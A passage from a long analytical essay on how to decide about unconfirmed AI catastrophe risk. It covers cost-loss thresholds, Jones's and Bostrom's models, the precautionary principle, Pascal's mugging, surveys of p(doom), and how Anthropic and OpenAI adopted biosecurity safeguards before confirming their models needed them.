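However, the large figures are inconsistent with the paper's own value of life. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 a person, but 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption and the spending in ten-year periods, so the model counts only about one year of spending when people pay for ten. With matching units, the same formula gives an optimal spending level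 of zero in the baseline, and a positive level only when the risk is above about 2.4%.

Jones's smaller proposals hold up better. In slides for a February 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he calls it easy to justify spending a third of 1% of US GDP on safety, or about $100 billion. That is less than $300 a person, so a year of this spending pays for itself if it removes about 1/350 of a 1% risk. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones recommends spending more, at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year. To pay for itself, ten years of spending at that level would have to remove about a twelfth of a 1% risk. That may be achievable, particularly if the cheapest safety work comes first, but judging this requires evidence about the work itself, which can't be derived from the value of a life.

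In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even at the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimates of that risk. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But they compare a risky future with one in which that spending guarantees a good outcome, so their figure is the value of complete safety, which no one can currently provide.

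### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones had earlier asked how much extinction risk people should accept for AI's possible benefits. In the simple model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), every year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so the risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. If the annual risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and they should switch the AI off immediately.

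If the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, people should eventually stop running it, because as they get richer they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another year of 10% growth. How soon they should stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk of extinction.

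In a second model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts the AI. The table lists the highest risk worth accepting for each of three possible rewards.

| γ | 10% annual growth | The same growth, and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

These percentages are all decision thresholds, like Aaronson's Faust parameter. When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much good consumption can do. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because they directly offset the risk of death. If people also care about the distant future almost as much as the present, halving the death rate can justify a risk of over 90%.

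Jones did not intend the numbers as a verdict on AI. The models leave out safety spending and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. They also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, whereas many people think extinction is worse.

### Lives on both sides

If AI could cure diseases, delaying it would cost lives as well as money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most of this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it raises life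 expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, as he acknowledges. Anyone who thinks it matters whether there are future generations will set a limit far below 97%. The 97% figure also assumes a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research continues, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is shortest when research is either very fast or very slow, because fast research soon makes most of the possible safety gains and slow research isn't worth waiting for.

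The sizing example can also compare the lives a delay would save with the lives it would lose. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would prevent all of those deaths from its first day, a one-year delay that removes a tenth of the extinction risk saves lives on balance only when that risk is above 7.8%. If AI would prevent one death in twenty, the threshold falls to 0.4%. So the case for a delay depends heavily on how soon AI would start saving lives, which people who argue about p(doom) may not discuss.

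The right amount of caution also depends on what a delay achieves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and more capable AI. The scenario uses numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development goes at full speed. To stay under a monthly limit on risk, the company would have to cut the danger of its final model by a factor of 57, which would take at least 17 months even if all its computing power went to safety research. It also has to finish development within 30 months, after which a rival might take the lead. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits. With somewhat more productive research, one policy reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but customers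 lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

Gan stresses that nobody has measured that productivity. A pause also leaves existing models in use, so any danger they pose continues. Bostrom adds that systems just short of superintelligence might make the waiting period more dangerous, for example by helping more people build biological weapons. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

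### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties invoke a precautionary principle. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The cost-loss rule is consistent with this version, since it never requires certainty. Stronger versions prohibit an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

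In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argued that every option carries risks, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids the precaution along with the activity. Such a rule seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

Nuclear power is one of his examples of this mistake. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, recall that an official commission expected the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to cause less than one case of cancer. Public alarm helped stop construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years, and they think air pollution from the coal and oil plants built instead surely harmed many more people. A strong precautionary rule for AI would have the same problem, because it would block a new model until somebody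 proved the model safe and block a pause until somebody proved that the pause would cause no deaths.

One answer is to apply the precautionary principle only to dangers that could ruin everyone, as Taleb and his colleagues do. This restriction makes sense because a society can recover from a decade of slow progress but not from extinction. But it doesn't settle the matter when the precaution also carries a risk of ruin. A pause in AI development would carry such a risk if it left the world without a defence against an engineered plague.

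The philosopher Jon Elster has explored another rule for cases where nobody can assess the probabilities, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. If every option could lead to extinction, the rule gives no basis for choosing between them, and someone has to judge which is more likely to lead to it.

### Treating 1% as certainty

According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), US vice-president Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that the government had to treat a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon "as a certainty in terms of our response".

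Cheney's rule ignores the probability of the threat, although he didn't inflate that probability by claiming the threat was likely. In the sizing example, a 1% risk justifies spending up to $8 trillion on a measure that removes a tenth of that risk. Treating the risk as certain would justify spending up to $800 trillion on the same measure, which is several times the world's annual output.

Under the doctrine, evidence also stops mattering once the credence passes 1%. If investigators lowered it from 60% to 2%, the government's response would not change. If the government had the money to deal with only one of two threats, it could not use their probabilities, say 2% and 60%, to choose between them. And if there were a 1% chance that its response would start a nuclear war, the doctrine would require it to treat the war as certain too.

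A 1% chance can easily justify questioning the scientists or guarding a port, but invading a country has a much higher threshold.

### Do frightened people ignore probabilities?

Ordinary people sometimes behave as if they followed Cheney's rule, a tendency Sunstein calls probability neglect. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, which Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe, the median participant said they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. Other participants, asked to imagine a painful but harmless electric shock, said they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of it and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

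In a similar test, Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half of the students read a vivid description of the cancer, which "eats away at the internal organs". The table shows the average answers.

| Cancer risk removed | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $212 |

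Removing a risk ten times as large should be worth about ten times as much. Students who read a plain description of the risk would pay four times as much to remove the larger risk, and those who read a vivid one hardly distinguished between the two risks.

However, each group had only 13 to 20 students, who chose from seven amounts, the highest being "$800 or more". Each student also saw only one probability. With nothing to compare it with, they may not have known whether 1 in 100,000 is large, regardless of how they felt about cancer. Asking the same people about both risks would show whether they ignore the difference or just can't judge a single number.

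In a follow-up, students said how much they would want to be paid to accept a real electric shock. The median was $50 both for a certain shock after class and for a 1% chance of one. The averages were about $1,280 and $660 respectively, but a few extreme answers inflated them, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because there were so few participants, these results are weak evidence that probability made no difference.

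Outrage may work the same way as fear. Zeckhauser and Sunstein's *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2009) cites a study by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared nuclear waste, which others impose on a neighbourhood, with radon gas, which seeps into a house naturally. The outrage over nuclear waste affected people's responses about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

These participants had read the probabilities, so they may have believed them and still not used them. That distinguishes probability neglect from the severity effect, in which people rate worse outcomes as more likely. Correcting an exaggerated p(doom) might therefore do little to calm someone who is picturing the end of the world. Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that campaigners often describe tragedies and rarely quote probabilities. They recommend that governments subject proposed safety rules to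 a cost-benefit review that counts relief from fear as a benefit. The same review would also catch cases where people ignore probabilities and do too little about likely dangers.

### Pascal's mugging

People who do multiply probabilities by losses can run into a different problem, because the threshold C/(rL) falls towards zero as the loss grows. If someone counts a million future lives for every person alive today, the $10 trillion measure is worth buying at a credence of 1 in 80 million. With a large enough loss, that person could end up basing every decision on a story that is almost certainly false. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of something good or bad enough outweighs any ordinary benefit.

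In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a case of this that he called Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom wrote it up for a philosophy journal two years later. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises something astronomically valuable in return. You don't believe him, so he raises the offer. If the offer can grow faster than your credence shrinks, paying him will eventually have a higher expected value than refusing.

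If you ignore every risk below some probability cutoff, your decision can depend on how someone describes the risk, as EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* explains. Suppose a disaster has a 1-in-20-million chance of happening each day, which is about 1 in 55,000 over a year. With a cutoff of one in a million, you would ignore the disaster if you considered its daily probability but prepare for it if you considered its yearly probability.

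Another reply is to start out more sceptical of bigger claims, giving someone only a 1-in-10ⁿ chance of being able to affect 10ⁿ people. The stranger then gains nothing by raising his offer. But the same rule makes it very hard to believe an astronomer who reports an asteroid on course for Earth.

Limiting the size of the loss also works, as it did for infinite consumption in Jones's table. The sizing example has such a limit because it counts only living people. A limit is harder to justify to someone who thinks every future life matters equally.

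A more practical reply concerns errors in the estimates. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that the option that looks best is often the one whose value people have overestimated most. The more speculative the option, the further it should fall short of its estimated value on average. This is a good reason to lower a speculative estimate of how much a precaution will help before using it in the cost-loss rule.

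People who work on AI safety often answer the charge that they are victims of a Pascal's mugging by saying that p(doom) is high. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, shows that this isn't enough. Suppose God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that handing over your wallet makes a difference is still tiny. For the same reason, the decision whether to work on AI safety should depend on the chance that your own work averts a catastrophe.

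Thornley thinks this chance is large enough, because the situation is unsettled and readers are at most about four personal connections away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. The connections are weak support, since almost everyone is that close to a president but few people influence one.

Two commenters on the post made better arguments. One replied that the debate is usually about what society should do, and a government has a much better chance than an individual of making a difference. The other argued that many small contributions can add up to a large one. If 10,000 people together lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each would lower it by an average of one in a million, saving 8,000 lives in expectation.

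People already act on chances that small. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* estimates that the chance of casting the deciding vote in an election with more than 10 million voters is below one in a million, but voting can still be worthwhile because the result affects so many people. People can estimate that chance from the many past elections, but there is no such record for the 10,000 safety workers, and the next person to join them may add much more or much less than the average.

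## What do published estimates of AI catastrophe measure?

The cost-loss rule requires a credence, and people who have none of their own often take one from a survey, a forecasting tournament or a famous researcher. Published estimates of AI catastrophe range from less than 0.01% to 99.9%, partly because people disagree and partly because they answered different questions. The table shows the main results.

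| Group and year | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| "Sceptical" group, 2023 | AI causes extinction or near-permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| "Concerned" group, 2023 | The same | 20% |
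| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

### How researchers got these numbers

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to change each other's minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group persuaded the other much, although participants could win prizes for good arguments.

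The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking on video calls, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided opinion is in general.

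The largest survey reached 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. On other questions in the survey, the share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

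The AI safety leaders in the table are 59 people who answered a survey in February 2026, before a meeting about existential risk. Most already thought the risk was worth devoting their careers to, so a high median is unsurprising. The newest expert figures, from May and June 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models the AI researchers' question. Language models learn from human writing, and their developers then train them further, so the 10% is probably not independent of human opinion.

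### Which catastrophe?

In the tournament, extinction meant that AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Many forecasters thought this would be very hard to bring about because people live in so many remote places. The AI experts thought AI was four times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction.

In the 2023 project, a catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover of the world that kept 8 billion people alive and comfortable would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after deciding such a takeover was more likely than they had thought. The same change of mind would not have lowered an answer to the AI researchers' question, which includes disempowerment.

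Respondents don't agree on what disempowerment means either. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another used the term only for futures in which few or none of our values survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups' estimates depended heavily on the event. The concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptics' for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 32 times (32% against 1%) for the death of more than 60% of humanity. The medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%, for the chance of any of several bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, whereas the sceptics expected most of it later.

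Lists of famous people's estimates usually leave out such details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 46% for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, and warns that definitions of "doom" vary. It puts the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts him at 50%. One person can honestly give two such figures, for example one based on their own reasoning and another adjusted for the views of people who disagree. Neither list specifies which kind of figure it gives.

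Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Most respondents probably had no settled estimate to report.

### Does the estimate assume that someone will act?

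A forecaster who expects governments to step in will give a lower number than one who expects them to do nothing, even if both think AI equally dangerous. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, a the chance that somebody does, and r the share of the risk that acting removes. The overall probability is then

p = p₀(1 − a × r).

If p₀ is 10% and both a and r are 90%, p is 1.9%. A minister whose threshold for acting is 5% might therefore decide not to act. But p is that low only because the forecaster expected her to act, so the right number for her decision is p₀, which is 10%.

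None of the questions in the table specifies what governments will do, and respondents seem to have made their own assumptions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts in 2023 said they did so because of the growing political response to AI. In the 2026 survey, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

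A survey at a public event at Harvard in 2026 adapted the AI researchers' question and added the word "unimpeded". The median answer was between 40% and 60%. The added word may have raised the answers, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk may also give higher estimates than others would.

"Nobody acts" is hard to define for AI. With an asteroid, the forecaster can leave out any attempt to deflect it. But companies try to make AI systems controllable as part of making a product that works, so there is no clear line between normal development and a precaution.

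### Credence or caution?

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in 2100, so for its long-range questions the tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. This neither encouraged nor penalized exaggeration in their own estimates. Those who best predicted the others' answers tended to give lower risk estimates themselves.

Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried the other forecasters were. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proven wrong. But deliberate caution could also produce extreme long-range forecasts, as could a sincere belief that AI will be fairly safe until it is much more powerful.

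Surveys don't score answers, and anyone who answers one today can expect campaigners to quote the result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the share of AI researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome as evidence of "broad consensus". Researchers could be tempted to round up if they are worried, or down if they dislike the campaign. The severity effect might also raise estimates unintentionally. It was only a few percentage points in the orchard experiments, but adding 3 points to a 1% estimate would quadruple it.

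Studies that asked about probabilities and priorities separately provide better evidence. The tournament's organizers asked how people would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. Superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, even though their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. By contrast, the safety leaders of 2026, whose median estimate was 25%, leaned very slightly towards spending less of their field's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. A high probability doesn't determine how additional money should be spent, since the most useful work may already have funding.

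Some of the sceptics in the 2023 project were also cautious. They thought catastrophe was unlikely, but that action was warranted at even lower probabilities. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another thought the policy response to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die should be the same as to a 25% chance.

Differences in values don't seem to explain the differences in probability estimates. *Why they disagree* broke arguments about AI into their premises. It traced disagreement over existential risk to beliefs about cause and effect in complex systems, and found no significant disagreement over moral values. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether forecasts converge once people have stated their values separately.

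People may call a risk "high" because they think it is likely or because it exceeds the level they would accept. Suppose a researcher warns of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. She specifies an event and a deadline but no probability. She may mean that the probability is 50%, or that it is 5% and she considers that intolerable.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these estimates. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and records of smaller impacts. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call their estimates "feelings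 dressed up as numbers". They also think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't meet this standard.

They think a good track record doesn't help, because it can't reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, it would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

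This overstates the problem, because most of those forecasts are about common events, where the two forecasters are equally good. Someone who checked only the second forecaster's 1% forecasts would find about five events in 1,000 forecasts instead of the expected ten, which is suspicious. If the true probabilities were one in a million, the rule of three would cast doubt on the 1% after about 300 forecasts with no event. The main difficulty is that skill at forecasting rare storms or bankruptcies may not make anyone good at forecasting extinction.

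Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect, for fair reasons, that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high p(doom) has become a way to show that one belongs.

Their argument about scoring is weaker. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, so they think an uncertain forecaster will choose the higher end of her range. But if she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, her best report is the average, about 0.5%. That average is her credence, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

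Molly Hickman, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before joining the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that everyone makes claims about the future, and that a number is clearer than a word like "negligible". Numbers also show how opinion changes. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion.

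In another of her examples, someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and would raise the first figure to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000. But this helps her case, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if she had written "very unlikely" each time.

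The Ukraine example is less helpful, since the event was months away and had visible warning signs. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had themselves warned before the tournament, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), that tournaments suit existential risk poorly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Early results haven't settled which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall.

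Unreliable estimates are not in themselves a reason for governments to do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

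How much the unreliability matters depends on the precaution. In the earlier example of a measure that removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold was 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) at a cost of $100 billion. Every median in the table is above that, including the sceptics' 0.12%. At a cost of $10 trillion, the threshold was 1.25%, which falls between the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction and the AI experts' 3%. The dispute over whose estimate to trust therefore affects only the decision about the $10 trillion measure. The separate argument about justification gives a government a reason to count lost freedom as part of a measure's cost, but it doesn't make catastrophe less likely.

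### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two numbers, Belief and Plausibility, alongside the probability. Belief counts only the evidence in favour of an outcome, while Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. In the paper's example, only three sides of a die are visible, one with a star and two blank. The Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, which is the chance if the hidden sides are all blank. The Plausibility is 4/6, which is the chance if they all have stars. Someone who assumes the hidden sides are like the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

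An expert divides 100% among evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

| Example | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Well-informed expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
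| Expert with little evidence | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Both experts give a probability of 25%, but only the first has much evidence for it. A government might spend money on precautions if its advisers are like the first expert, and on research if they are like the second. Lohn also shows that the sceptical and concerned groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it.

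The extra numbers are less helpful for deciding whether to take a precaution. For a single expert, Belief and Plausibility can serve as the lowest and highest probabilities that fit the evidence. The precaution is worthwhile if the Belief is above the decision threshold and not worthwhile if the Plausibility is below it. The second expert's range is 0.1% to 99.7%, so almost any threshold falls inside it, and the government still has to decide how to treat ignorance.

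Combining experts' estimates adds further choices. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each expert's judgment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming.

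Lohn also expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so lead to more aggressive policy. That would be a mistake if officials treated Plausibility as a probability. For the second expert, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7% and the Plausibility of no catastrophe is 99.9%, so a headline with only the first figure would make a lack of evidence look like a prediction of catastrophe.

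### Planning for AI to arrive early

Dates can mislead in the same way as probabilities. Someone who thinks AI probably won't outperform skilled professionals at most jobs until about 2050 might still prepare for it to happen by 2030.

One reason is that being unprepared may do more harm than preparing too soon, as for the health agency that planned for its 20th percentile. Another is that there will be time later to prepare for a late arrival. Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher is choosing between two projects and thinks there is a 20% chance that such AI arrives by 2030. The first project would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if AI arrives by then, and would otherwise be useless. The second would help only if AI arrives later, and would then lower the risk by 0.3 points, because many other people will have had time to do similar work. The first project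 lowers the risk by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, and the second by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 points. She should choose the first, even though she thinks it will probably be useless.

The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 estimated when AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median date was 2030 for a 25% chance and 2033 for a 50% chance. A leader who held those median views might plan for 2030 because each year of being prepared too late seemed three times as bad as each year of being prepared too early. An outsider could easily mistake that plan for a forecast.

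Planning for an early date also has drawbacks. A student who skips a doctorate to work on safety immediately may have less to contribute if powerful AI arrives in 2050, and a field that funds only quick projects may never start the slow ones. If the chance of arrival by 2030 were 5% instead of 20%, the researcher's first project would lower the risk by only 0.1 points on average, and she should choose the second.

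## How do AI developers and governments act on dangers they have not confirmed?

A developer has to choose the safeguards for a new model before anyone knows how dangerous it is. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the new model needed them. OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its user. Both companies worried that someone with little training might use their systems to make a biological weapon.

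### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and specifies the protections a model needs once it reaches them. One threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it needs the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic says a model also needs them if the company has not yet determined that it is far enough below the threshold, so they can be required without confirmation that the model has reached it.

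Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 protections but could not rule it out. OpenAI took a similar position in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the document it published about the new model and its tests. It had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of "High" capability, but decided to treat the agent as High anyway. Both companies stated their caution separately from what they believed about the models' capabilities, but neither gave a probability.

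| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some stand-in tasks for weapons work; some outside testers found it different in kind from earlier models | Slightly better than models that OpenAI already considered close to the threshold |
| Stated probability of the capability | None | None |
| Reason for acting | Anthropic could not rule out the need | Small improvements can add up to a dangerous one |
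| Precaution judged unnecessary | The stricter ASL-4 protections | "High" treatment for cybersecurity |

OpenAI was unsure because the agent's test results were mixed. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it beat OpenAI's earlier models but scored below the median for 19 PhD scientists. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than the earlier models, though all of them beat the average human expert score. Seven outside experts thought that it could help graduate students a great deal but that its errors could still set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

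How sure should a company be before it acts on results like these? Suppose filters that block dangerous answers cost $50 million a year, counting the legitimate questions they also block, and would prevent half of the harm from an attack that does $100 billion of damage. By the cost-loss rule, they are worth having if the annual chance of an attack is above 0.1%. If a capable model without filters would create a 1% annual chance of one, the company should turn them on once its credence in the capability passes 10%. It could be 85% sure that the model is harmless and still be right to filter it. (These figures are invented.)

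Anthropic expected its filters for Opus 4 to add only moderate computing costs and to affect a narrow range of traffic, and it offered exemptions to organizations it had vetted. It also wanted practice with the safeguards before it needed them. That practice would be useful however dangerous Opus 4 was, which offset some of the burden of acting early. If further tests showed that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic could remove the protections. A company needs less evidence to adopt a precaution it can undo, because the harm from a mistake lasts only until the company corrects it.

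Nobody can completely rule out a danger, so a company that never states a probability could use this reasoning to justify almost any restriction. Both companies did rule some things out. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, did not come close to the ASL-3 threshold, and OpenAI found the agent's hacking skills below High. But outsiders can't tell whether "could not rule out" meant a 30% chance or a 0.3% chance, and in the filter example, only a 30% chance would justify the filter.

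### When the label loses its caveat

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had classified ChatGPT agent as High, and said this "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. But OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could do this. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI uses "High" both for models that have the capability and for models it treats as if they had it. OpenAI later treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High too, with almost the same caveat.

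The same ambiguity puzzled a reader of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, who asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. The safeguards may be identical, but someone estimating the risk of a biological attack should raise their estimate much more for the first model than for the second. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative made this distinction and praised OpenAI for using the High classification without definitive evidence.

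The right safeguards can also differ between users of a single model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes two releases of the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. A vetted laboratory is less likely to misuse the model and loses more when a filter blocks its work, so the threshold for filtering its requests should be higher.

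Safeguards also work only where they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes missing filters on platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. In its earlier account of the threat, an attacker would need help with long, failure-prone processes over many conversations. But the discovery made the company think it more likely that there were similar gaps it didn't know about, and it retroactively raised its February 2026 risk rating from "very low" to "low". Learning about its own blind spots was a proper reason to revise its estimate of a past risk.

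### What does "low" risk mean?

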